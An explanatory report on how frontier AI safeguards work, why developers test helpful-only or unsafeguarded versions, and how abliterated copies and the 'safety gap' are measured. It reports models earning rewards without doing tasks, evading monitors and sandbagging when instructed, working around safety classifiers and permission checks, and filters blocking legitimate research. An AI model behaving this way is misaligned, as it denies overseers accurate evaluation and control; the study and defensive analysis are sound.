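# Frontier AI models used without their safeguards: development versions, leaks, copies and access controls

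## What are a model's safeguards, and where do they sit?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. The best known are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, which take in and produce text and can operate other software. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the output becomes useful. Anyone with the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model.

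A model that can tutor a student in virology may also be able to help someone build a weapon. Developers therefore add safeguards, meaning everything that limits a model's harmful use or behaviour: safety training, instructions, filters, monitoring and account checks. The public normally uses a model with these safeguards in place. The developer's staff, its contractors and some outside testers often use an unsafeguarded version, which lacks one or more of the public version's safeguards. Such a version may lack a single filter or nearly every safeguard, so the term is unclear unless the missing safeguards are named.

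### One request through a public chatbot

Suppose that a person asks a public chatbot for detailed help in producing a biological weapon. The first layer of safeguards is control over accounts. A developer can ask for proof of identity, refuse service in some countries and close accounts that break its rules. In the second half of 2025, banned users of Claude filed about 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed its decision in about 1,700 cases, or about 3%. These figures do not show how many of the other bans were right. A developer can also treat an account differently without closing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released GPT-6 Astra, describes a stricter refusal policy for accounts that it assesses as higher risk. Checks are weaker when people use a model through another company's product. OpenAI advises companies that build on its models to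 verify their customers but does not enforce that advice, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of the controls that providers place around running models.

Next the message passes to an input classifier. A classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and can block those it classifies as dangerous. By the chip maker NVIDIA's definition, an input filter can either reject a message, which ends all further processing, or alter it, for instance by masking sensitive data (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

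Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company built its filters, the Constitutional Classifiers. Staff wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses of the model into prohibited ones, ones that might be permissible but touch on the same dangers, and clearly permissible ones. They used it to generate artificial requests and answers of each kind, then trained language models on those examples to block harmful exchanges and let the rest through. At launch in May 2025, the classifiers covered only biological weapons and were designed to block long, repeated assistance rather than isolated facts that anyone can look up. *Exstill* (2026) describes a two-tier system for the thinking models of OpenAI's GPT-5 family, in which a fast classifier identifies the topic and a reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the response.

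Some filters check for known material without interpreting its meaning. To find images of child abuse, Anthropic compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with the fingerprints of known images. Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic sent to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from this matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material.

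If the request passes the input filter, software assembles the full text that the model will receive. It starts the user's message with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions in ordinary language from the developer or the business that runs the service. The same software controls which tools the model can use, and it can check each tool's inputs and outputs. A system prompt works only to the extent that the model has learned to follow it. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes tests on a version of Claude that the company had trained to refuse less often. That version rarely refused, even when the system prompt told it to.

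The model itself then processes the request. In training, developers reward a model for declining harmful requests until it does so by default. This trained refusal is the oldest and most widespread safeguard. Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's models ran under a baseline standard that included it, as Anthropic explained when it introduced the classifiers. Trained refusal sometimes fails against jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers write to get around a model's limits. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. These rates apply to deliberate attacks, not to ordinary harmful requests. But an attacker can try more than once, and even Astra did not refuse 8.5% of the requests, which leaves those for the other layers to catch.

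If the model starts to answer, an output classifier checks the reply. Anthropic's version scores the text token by token (a token is a word or part of one) as it streams to the user. As soon as the score crosses a threshold, the classifier stops the reply and the user sees an error message. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* suggests that people blocked during legitimate work rephrase the message or continue with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model with different protections. It also acknowledges that some harmless material triggers the filters, including the strings of characters that programmers' tools use to identify each version of their code.

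A request can thus be blocked at input, refused by the model, blocked at output, or answered. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of a filter named Jev, counts these outcomes separately. In the configuration that used all of these safeguards, Jev rejected requests with high harm scores immediately and reviewed the model's reply only when the score fell in a middle range. In a configuration with input filtering, Jev blocked 517 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 181 unsafe prompts from a second collection, XSTest, but it also blocked 24 safe XSTest prompts.

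In the last layer, developers log conversations, and automated monitors or human reviewers check them later. These monitors can be more accurate than live classifiers because nobody is waiting for the result, but the user may already have read the answer by the time they flag it. Anthropic described later monitoring as an important backstop in May 2025, but by February 2026 it had given the measure less weight because the results were not "actionable enough". Other kinds of later review have found misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 through August 2026, all of them on the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Investigators found none on the Fable and Mythos models, which Anthropic says have stronger cyber safeguards, but they may have missed some.

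Developers use what reviewers learn to improve the earlier layers. When Anthropic discovers a new jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations and train a classifier on them, aiming to fix the problem within days to weeks. The company also pays outsiders up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many questions, and by early 2026 more than 100 people were taking part each month. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the American and British government AI institutes each examined several iterations of the classifiers before the company deployed them.

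### Which layers are in the weights

Of these layers, only trained refusal is in the weights. The others are software around the model and work only where somebody has connected them.

A developer usually offers a model at many endpoints, the network addresses where a running model takes requests, and engineers must switch on the software safeguards at each one. The chatbot has an endpoint, as does the programming interface (API) through which other companies send requests. Cloud firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell access, and the developer's own staff have separate endpoints. In May 2025 Anthropic listed its classifiers as consistent across third-party environments. That same month, a setting meant only for internal use turned off both blocking and logging on the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models and rate them. This required no change to the models'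 weights. The problem lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the company's later disclosure.

Even when a safeguard is active, its effect can depend on how the user accesses the model. OpenAI's monitor on Astra stops the model when it appears to be taking unauthorised actions. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be asked to review the action and can then continue, but through the API the task simply stops.

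Each layer also uses computing power and adds delay. Anthropic described its classifiers' overhead as moderate, while OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring every use of tools by Astra's outside users. Small filters have much less overhead. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, which take about 92 and 19 milliseconds per check on a single data-centre chip. Overhead is one of several reasons for leaving layers out.

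### The stages of a model's life

The first stage of training produces a base model, which has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Developers have not yet trained it to follow instructions or to refuse, so it has no safeguards in its weights. They protect the outside world mostly by controlling who can access the model.

Further training turns the base model into an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for success. During training the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, and can return to them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, during the training of Mythos Preview, staff saw signs that the model was earning rewards without doing the assigned work, discarded three days of training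 and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. How firmly a checkpoint refuses harmful requests depends on when the developer saved it. Checkpoints usually lack the public product's filters, although developers have begun to add other protections at this stage. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI encrypts checkpoints, monitors all of a model's actions and written reasoning during a task, and lets staff use a model internally only after it passes an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

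A helpful-only model is a variant of a production model that follows instructions without refusing harmful ones. Anthropic makes one for each production model through light additional training. It uses the variant mainly to measure dangerous abilities in fields such as biology, where the ordinary model would refuse to take part, and also to produce training data for classifiers. Because the variant has almost no trained refusal left, any protection has to come from the software around it and from limits on who may use it. Anthropic reports that staff do not generally use these variants for everyday coding or advice.

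A release candidate is the version a developer plans to publish if the final tests go well. It normally refuses the same requests as the public version will, but the developer turns the software layers on or off depending on the test. Evaluators testing the classifiers need them running, while those measuring how well the model can attack a computer network need to work without interference from the cyber filters. Anthropic gives this second group reduced safeguards.

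The public version of a model has the most safeguards, though not always every layer. In February 2026, Anthropic ran real-time classifiers on Claude Opus 4.6 but kept the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 under baseline protections, mainly usage rules, refusal training and channels for reporting problems. Some models are not released to the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, "Model 2", in August 2026 and said it had no current plans to release it externally. Only the developer's own staff and systems use such a model, which is known as internal deployment. Developers can also create variants after a model's release. Claude Gov, a version for US national security work, refuses less than the public model, and Anthropic did not monitor its use as of February 2026.

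### Six ways of reaching a model

Members of the public may reach a model through the public product, and employees through an internal endpoint. Outside contractors use vendor platforms to rate, test or converse with a developer's models. External testers, including government institutes and specialist firms, may also have access. People can bypass the developer's systems by running a copy of the weights or by using a distilled copy, which is another model trained on the original's outputs to acquire some of its abilities.

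In the table, "present" means the layer is normally there, "optional" means its presence depends on the version or on how someone has set up the route, and "absent" means the route does not include the original developer's layer.

| Way of reaching the model | Account and identity checks | Input classifier | System prompt and software | Trained refusal | Output classifier | Logging and later review |
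|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | present | present | present | present | present | present |
| Internal endpoint | present | optional | optional | optional | optional | optional |
| Vendor platform | optional | optional | optional | optional | optional | optional |
| External tester's access | present | optional | optional | optional | optional | optional |
| Copied weights | absent | absent | absent | present | absent | absent |
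| Distilled copy | absent | absent | absent | optional | absent | absent |

Identity checks count as optional on vendor platforms because the vendor may do the screening instead of the developer. External testers sometimes receive more than one version of a model. For example, biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte examined both standard and helpful-only variants of Claude. Copied weights keep trained refusal only if the original had it, and anyone who holds the copy can remove it. Whether a distilled copy refuses requests depends on what data the new developer collected and what they trained the copy to do. People who run copies can install their own filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard classifiers, but nothing forces them to.

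Safeguards differ between developers, and outsiders can see only part of them. *Beyond Training* notes that Google keeps its classifiers' thresholds secret and that Anthropic has not published a full list of the reasons its filters refuse requests. Developers differ more in how they monitor internal use. In February 2026, Anthropic's automatic screening for bioweapons misuse covered much but not all internal traffic, whereas in September OpenAI described universal monitoring for the development and internal use of Astra-class models. The difference may partly reflect the dates, since by the end of August Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal work in which models act on their own.

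### Misuse, and a model that exceeds its task

Safeguards address two risks. One is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the model to do harm. The other is that the model acts beyond its task, with no malicious user involved. OpenAI treats these as separate pathways to severe cyber harm and notes that the second exists during internal development as well as after release.

An input classifier that looks for dangerous requests does little against the second risk, because the request may be innocent. Anthropic has pointed out that its bioweapons screening does not target sabotage by a model. Monitoring for this risk has to cover what the model does. OpenAI's system for Astra, for example, checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. Developers also test models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them away from other systems.

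This kind of monitoring has known limits. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to evade the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded on certain sabotage tasks. Astra was following instructions in that test, and in OpenAI's other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI therefore regards the model's alignment as the main defence against this risk and monitoring as an additional layer.

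## Why do developers run models without safeguards?

Developers run some models without safeguards because nobody has added them yet. In other cases, they remove safeguards because a refusal or a blocked answer would interfere with the work.

### Safety training comes late

Checkpoints from before refusal training do not reliably refuse anything. Developers may test them anyway, rather than wait until safety training ends, because early tests give them more time to react if the model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 throughout training to see how its dangerous abilities developed, as described in the model's *System Card* (2026), the developer's public report on its tests. Outside organisations have tested early checkpoints of OpenAI's models since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

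The choice of filters also depends on such tests, which measure what each model can do. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5.5 broad biology filters, which limit some research that could do good as well as harm. It judged the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 less able to help develop new biological weapons, so it gave them narrower filters.

Developers then keep adjusting the filters after release. Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are two configurations of the same weights. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser biology and cyber filters and is open only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1's filters make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch.

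Late tuning is a good explanation for missing refusals but a weaker one for missing filters, because a developer can put an old classifier around a new model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, and in principle those filters could have run around the new model's checkpoints too.

### A refusal hides what a model can do

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers or run a propaganda campaign. A model that refuses a test question gets no credit, even if it could have answered correctly.

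As an invented example, suppose a model can solve 60 of the 100 tasks in a hacking test but refuses half of the tasks. If it refuses easy and hard tasks equally often, its expected score is 60 × 0.5 = 30. A weaker model that can solve only 40 tasks but never refuses would score 40 and look more dangerous.

Ignoring the refused tasks corrects for this only if those tasks are typical. The model solved 30 of the 50 tasks it attempted, or 60%, which is its true ability. If it had instead refused all 40 tasks that it cannot solve and 10 that it can, it would have solved 50 out of 50. If it had refused 50 tasks that it can solve, it would have solved 10 out of 50. The corrected result can therefore range from 20% to 100% with no change in the model's ability. In practice, refusals are unlikely to be random, because developers train models to refuse the most dangerous requests, which are the tasks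 that matter most in such a test.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it tested whether its models could run online influence campaigns. In July 2026 the fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused to take part, so the test could not measure its ability. Anthropic also tested a helpful-only version, which was well below the level needed to run a campaign by itself. In early September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic considered the result inconclusive because scores on the test were already near the top and the targets were simulated people. Three weeks later, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model's helpful-only version did better than Opus 5's and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1's. Anthropic would have missed these differences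 if it had tested only versions that refused.

Developers run some cyber tests on a public model only with its safeguards disabled. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test covers 1,829 publicly known software flaws. Opus 5.5 found 81.3% of them with its safeguards disabled, and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

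Human experts also need unrestricted answers. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave specialists a helpful-only model and asked them to work through their own biological scenarios from start to finish. The specialists rated how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI included the results in its pre-release assessment.

Anthropic ran a comparable exercise with Mythos 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the findings. Thirteen of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. This was their own opinion, and no report in the exercise had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The public Fable 5.2 would have been a poor substitute, because its filters block most biology research tasks.

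Removing refusals does not guarantee an accurate score, because a model can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic looked for this in Opus 4.6 by drawing 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from four snapshots (its word for checkpoints): two partly trained, one final and one helpful-only. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate mistakes and low helpfulness, according to the company's description, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This check can miss sandbagging that the grader fails to recognize. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to underperform in tests without detection.

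A helpful-only model's score overstates what an ordinary user can get, because the public never uses that version. But the model's underlying ability matters if an attacker finds a jailbreak or steals the weights. Anthropic therefore tests Mythos 5.1 to learn what the model can do and Fable 5.1 to learn what the public will experience.

For models with published weights, even a helpful-only score can underestimate what an attacker could do, because the attacker can train the model further. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them as an attacker might, to estimate the worst that someone could achieve in fields such as biology and hacking. Outside assessors reviewed this work, and OpenAI changed this training in response.

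### What system cards disclose

The Opus 4.6 card lists several snapshots with broad safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. In tests where the model used software tools to carry out tasks as an agent, evaluators took several samples from each. Anthropic therefore did not base its conclusions only on versions trained to refuse harmful requests.

In the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, by contrast, results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise stated, and each section names the configuration that Anthropic tested. The labels are not always precise, though. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place and "more permissive safeguards" in another. The second description must be more accurate, since the card reports that Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

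The meaning of "helpful-only" also varies between Anthropic's cards. The Fable and Mythos card uses it for a version without any safeguards, while the Opus 5.5 card uses it for a variant with "reduced safety training". If Anthropic removed more of the safety training from one variant than from the other, their influence-campaign scores are not strictly comparable. The newest card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, may not clarify the term, because Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between its opening section on training and those of earlier cards.

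OpenAI defines helpful-only models as ones that answer any request, even a harmful one. It let outside organisations test GPT-5 for biological and cyber dangers, both with and without safety mitigations. Running the same test both ways shows how much ability the mitigations hide. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the document to clarify which alignment tests it had constructed after training.

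Differences like these make it hard to compare companies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) checked developers' reports on chemical and biological tests against a reporting framework called STREAM. All the reports were weak at detailing elicitation conditions, the settings and methods testers use to draw out a model's abilities. Without those details, a low score could mean that the model is weak or that testers failed to draw out its abilities.

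### A model for comparison

Researchers also compare safety-trained models with helpful-only models. If a safety-trained model responds to harmful requests much like a model that never refuses, its safety training has probably failed on those requests.

Large companies keep most of their helpful-only models to themselves, so Zhao and Dong (2025) built a set for other researchers, described in *Jinx*. They made variants of ten models with published weights, from the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss families. They gave the originals and the variants 100 harmful prompts and had another language model judge the answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 99% of the prompts, and its Jinx variant refused 2%. For Qwen3-32B, the refusal rate fell from 89% to zero.

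The variants also lost some ability. Qwen3-32B dropped from 66.9% to 62.6% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 87.1% to 80.1% on a mathematics test. The smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 75.0% to 63.3% on the same mathematics test. Zhao and Dong call the losses minor, which understates a drop of almost 12 points, although the test has only 64 problems. Such losses matter when developers use helpful-only models to measure danger. If the invented model from the hacking example lost 7 of its 60 solvable tasks along with its refusals, it would score 53, which is an underestimate but still much closer to the truth than 30.

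Zhao and Dong also hope that the comparison can expose deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. Their experiments measure refusal and ability and compare a few pairs of answers, but they do not test whether the comparison can expose deception. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would look nothing like Jinx when tested, but could still behave badly elsewhere.

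Zhao and Dong write that nobody should use Jinx in a product or give end users access to it. But once people can download a model, its makers have little power to enforce such a rule.

### Attackers, raters and training data

Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, often requires developers to test each layer of safeguards separately. If every layer is on and an attack fails, the tester may not know which layer stopped it. A strong filter can also hide that the model behind it refuses less than it should.

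Anthropic runs many agent tests without the extra safeguards of its products. In one test, it gave its models 61 harmful coding requests, such as writing malware, ten times each. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the time, Opus 5.5 81.0% and Mythos 5.1 88.5%. These figures measure the models' trained refusal, not how many requests would get through the finished products, but they do show where the other safeguards have more requests to block.

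Human raters need to see the model's answers for a similar reason. Anthropic uses contractors' choices between answers to improve its models. If a filter replaces one of two answers with an error message, the rater can't compare them and the developer learns nothing about the blocked answer.

Developers also need harmful examples to train filters. A classifier trained only on refusals would be of little use for catching a detailed answer to a dangerous question, and a model that refuses will not write that answer. A helpful-only model can produce many such examples, which is one of the uses Zhao and Dong propose for Jinx. This text can itself be dangerous, so a developer has to protect the data as well as the model.

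### Legitimate work that filters block

Filters also hinder people who mean no harm. The filters on Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks and penetration testing, in which a security specialist attacks a system to check its defences. This is everyday work for many laboratories and security firms. When a filter blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead.

In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the new safeguards are just as robust. Help Net Security reports that cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. These figures include both correct and mistaken blocks, so they do not show how many harmless requests the filters still stop. Anthropic deliberately accepts some mistaken blocks. It chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at hacking, and it acknowledged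 that the filters would keep blocking some harmless uses.

Safeguards can mistakenly block work that has nothing to do with security. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal software blog, cites Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, and paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards interrupting tasks with no cyber content. The two models have identical weights, so the safeguards are the most likely cause.

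Companies respond by loosening some filters for certain users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Google offers vetted defenders Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a variant with looser cyber limits, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has worked with Anthropic through 2026 to find flaws in its own code. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that Mythos 5.2 scored roughly twice as high as Mythos 5.1 on vulnerability discovery metrics. Mozilla is a close partner of Anthropic, but his account shows why a defender would want the less restricted version.

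### Which safeguards could stay on?

A test of dangerous ability needs to run without refusals and live filters because they change the answers a user receives. The developer could still log every request and answer for later review, which would not change the score.

Good records make such tests more reliable. Anthropic could check 1,000 transcripts for sandbagging because it had kept them. OpenAI let several outside organisations read its models' written reasoning for the same purpose.

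Monitoring also helps when no user has bad intentions. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. OpenAI monitors outside customers who use Astra with tools through a system similar to its internal one, which suggests that a developer can monitor a model and still use it for development. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a section on monitoring during training and evaluations.

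A monitor that can interrupt the model needs more care because, like a refusal, it could lower a test score. Testers can set the monitor to record what happens inside the sandbox and intervene only when the model reaches outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Stopping such an attack on a real company does not remove anything the test needs to measure.

One argument for keeping fewer records is that stored test questions could end up in a developer's training data. A later model could then learn the answers, and the test would lose its value. OpenAI offers outside testers "zero-data retention where needed", meaning that it does not store their requests or the answers. But the testers can keep the log themselves, so protecting the test doesn't require going without records.

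Researchers may also want to know how a model behaves when it appears to be unobserved. They can leave monitoring on for this, but the model must not be able to detect it. Such tests are becoming harder to design. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model.

The table applies this reasoning to each purpose. In every row, the developer can also restrict access to the people doing the work.

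| Purpose | What is missing or in the way | What can stay on |
|---|---|---|
| Testing early checkpoints | Refusal training has not happened yet | Logging, later review, a sandbox and, where they do not distort the test, older filters |
| Measuring dangerous abilities | Trained refusal and live filters | Logging, later review and a sandbox |
| Comparing a model with one that never refuses | The comparison model's trained refusal and filters | Logging and later review |
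| Testing one safeguard | Other safeguards that could stop the same request | The safeguard under test, logging and later review |
| Rating answers | Filters that remove the answers under review | Trained refusal, filters for unrelated dangers, logging and later review |
| Writing examples to train filters | Trained refusal and filters on the topic concerned | Filters on other topics, logging and later review |
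| Specialist work | Filters in the specialist's own field | Filters in other fields, most trained refusal, logging and later review |

Specialists need the narrowest exemptions from safeguards. A security firm looking for software flaws doesn't need a model without biology filters. In February 2026, Anthropic was already manually vetting the users it exempted from its classifiers. The exemptions needed for rating work can be nearly as narrow. Contractors who compare ordinary conversations rarely need answers about biological weapons and never need logging turned off, but the faulty setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms turned off both logging and blocking.

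## How differently does the same model behave without its safeguards?

The most direct comparisons use open models, because anyone can run the original beside an altered copy. One such comparison followed a break-in at Prime Intellect, a company that runs open models for paying customers. On 8 November 2026 an intruder replaced a running copy of V4.1 Flash, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with an abliterated version, meaning a published copy that someone had altered so that it hardly ever refuses. The altered copy answered that deployment's requests for about 53 hours, according to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*.

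The company later compared the two versions on three public collections of harmful requests. JailbreakBench covers misuse such as malware, fraud and disinformation. StrongREJECT deals largely with common crimes. HarmBench ranges from harassment and cybercrime to chemical and biological weapons.

| Benchmark | Original refused | Abliterated copy refused |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 (98%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
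| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 (97.1%) | 2 of 313 (0.6%) |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 (82.5%) | 0 of 240 (0%) |

Across all three prompt sets, the original model refused 600 of 653 prompts and the copy refused 3. The original failed to refuse 42 of the HarmBench prompts, so refusals could not drop as much on that set.

The intruder did not change the surrounding software, including the server settings and the template that formats conversations. The difference in refusals therefore almost certainly comes from the weights.

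Prime Intellect also ran two tests of ability: GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and τ-bench, in which a model uses tools to help simulated customers. It describes the results as "unaffected" but gives no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how large a change it would still describe that way. Zhao and Dong's Jinx variants, by comparison, stopped refusing requests but scored up to 12 points lower on a mathematics test.

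A customer who used the model for ordinary work might not have noticed the swap. Prime Intellect contacted the affected customers and advised those who depended on the model's refusals to review their outputs. The company does not log requests at its endpoints, so it cannot tell from its own records whether anyone received a dangerous answer.

### Answers to a declared terrorist

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, found a similarly steep drop in a model from Meta. In October 2026 it released the second edition of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, for which it tested 162 models and ranked 134, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. Researchers put more than 200 requests to each model in three framings, according to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*. The user openly declared a terrorist purpose in one, presented the request as part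 of a clandestine operation in another, and claimed to be a safety researcher in the third. There were 627 prompts in all.

The benchmark scores each model out of 100 for how consistently it refuses. The most severe subjects carry more weight, so the scores are not refusal rates. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta introduced in 2024, scored 97. An abliterated version scored about 3, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. When a self-declared terrorist asked for advice on attacking people with a vehicle, the original declined and the altered version returned an 18-point list.

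The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that all 13 abliterated models failed the October test, but so did many other models. A model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Of the 134 ranked models, 81 failed, another 51 gave some useful advice, and only two, both from Anthropic, passed. The fall from 97 to 3 is therefore better evidence of abliteration's effect than the 13 failures are.

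The models gave a usable response just under 2% of the time when the user claimed to be a terrorist, and 16.9% of the time when the user claimed to be a safety researcher. The first figure probably excludes the 13 abliterated models among the 134 tested, because if they had answered nearly everything, they alone would have raised it to almost 10%. Still, 24 models gave the supposed terrorist at least one complete answer, so at least 11 of those 24 had not been abliterated.

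The organisation had seen the same pattern in a smaller pilot, which its director describes in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026). The pilot collected almost 2,500 responses from 27 models, two of them abliterated. Compliance across the sample rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose changed from harm to research. The two abliterated models complied with 89% and 100% of requests, so the stated purpose could make little difference to them. The paper gives no separate rates for the original versions of these two models, so the Llama scores are the more direct comparison.

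The two editions used different models and prompts, so their percentages do not show whether safeguards improved between July and October. Both results suggest that trained refusal depends heavily on how a user explains a request. A user may get an answer from an ordinary model by lying about the purpose, which is usually unnecessary with an abliterated model.

### Measuring the safety gap

Neither comparison combines a model's willingness to answer with its knowledge of the subject. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has tried to do so with a measure that it calls the safety gap. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a finished model and the same model with its safeguards removed. They estimate those capabilities by multiplying two rates:

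effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = capability without safeguards − capability with safeguards

The accuracy scores come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions test knowledge related to causing harm but are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. To keep any refusals from affecting the score, the researchers counted whichever of the four options the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, even if it would have declined to reply.

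To measure compliance, the researchers generated 283 questions about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. Another language model judged whether each reply complied or refused.

The largest model tested, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). It answered 85% of the biology questions correctly both with and without its safeguards, but it complied with 3% of the dangerous biology requests with them and 80% without them. Its effective capability therefore rose from 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03, to 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The difference, about 0.65, is the safety gap. The same calculation gives gaps of 0.59 for chemistry and 0.51 for hacking.

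The next table shows this calculation for the biology results of both model families in the study, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It uses the only removal method that the researchers applied at every model size.

| Model | Compliance before | Compliance after | Capability after removal | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 58% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 70% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
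| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 73% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39% | 81% | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 78% | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 80% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% | 51% | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75% | 79% | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 98% | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20% | 95% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21% | 92% | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that dangerous capability without safeguards and the safety gap both grow with model size. The table supports the first claim well. Capability after safeguards are removed roughly doubles from the smallest to the largest Llama model. It more than triples across the Qwen family, although it levels off among the three largest models.

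The safety gap grows less steadily. It is smaller for both 70-billion-parameter Llama models than for the 8-billion-parameter one, because the larger models already complied with many dangerous requests with their safeguards in place. The smallest Qwen model complied with 74% of requests in its original form. Trying to remove its safeguards made it comply less often and answer fewer questions correctly, which produced a negative gap.

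A small safety gap can therefore mean that a model knows little or that its original safeguards were weak. Llama 3.1 70B has nearly the same gap as the 1B model but twice the capability once safeguards are removed. The capability column is more useful than the gap for judging what an attacker could get from a model without safeguards.

The result also depends on how the researchers removed the safeguards. With a second method, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance rose to 98% and its gap rose to about 0.73. One of the two methods also lowered the quality of the model's answers to harmless trivia questions from 93% to 70%, while the other lowered it only to 92%. The model's multiple-choice accuracy barely changed with either method, so multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers.

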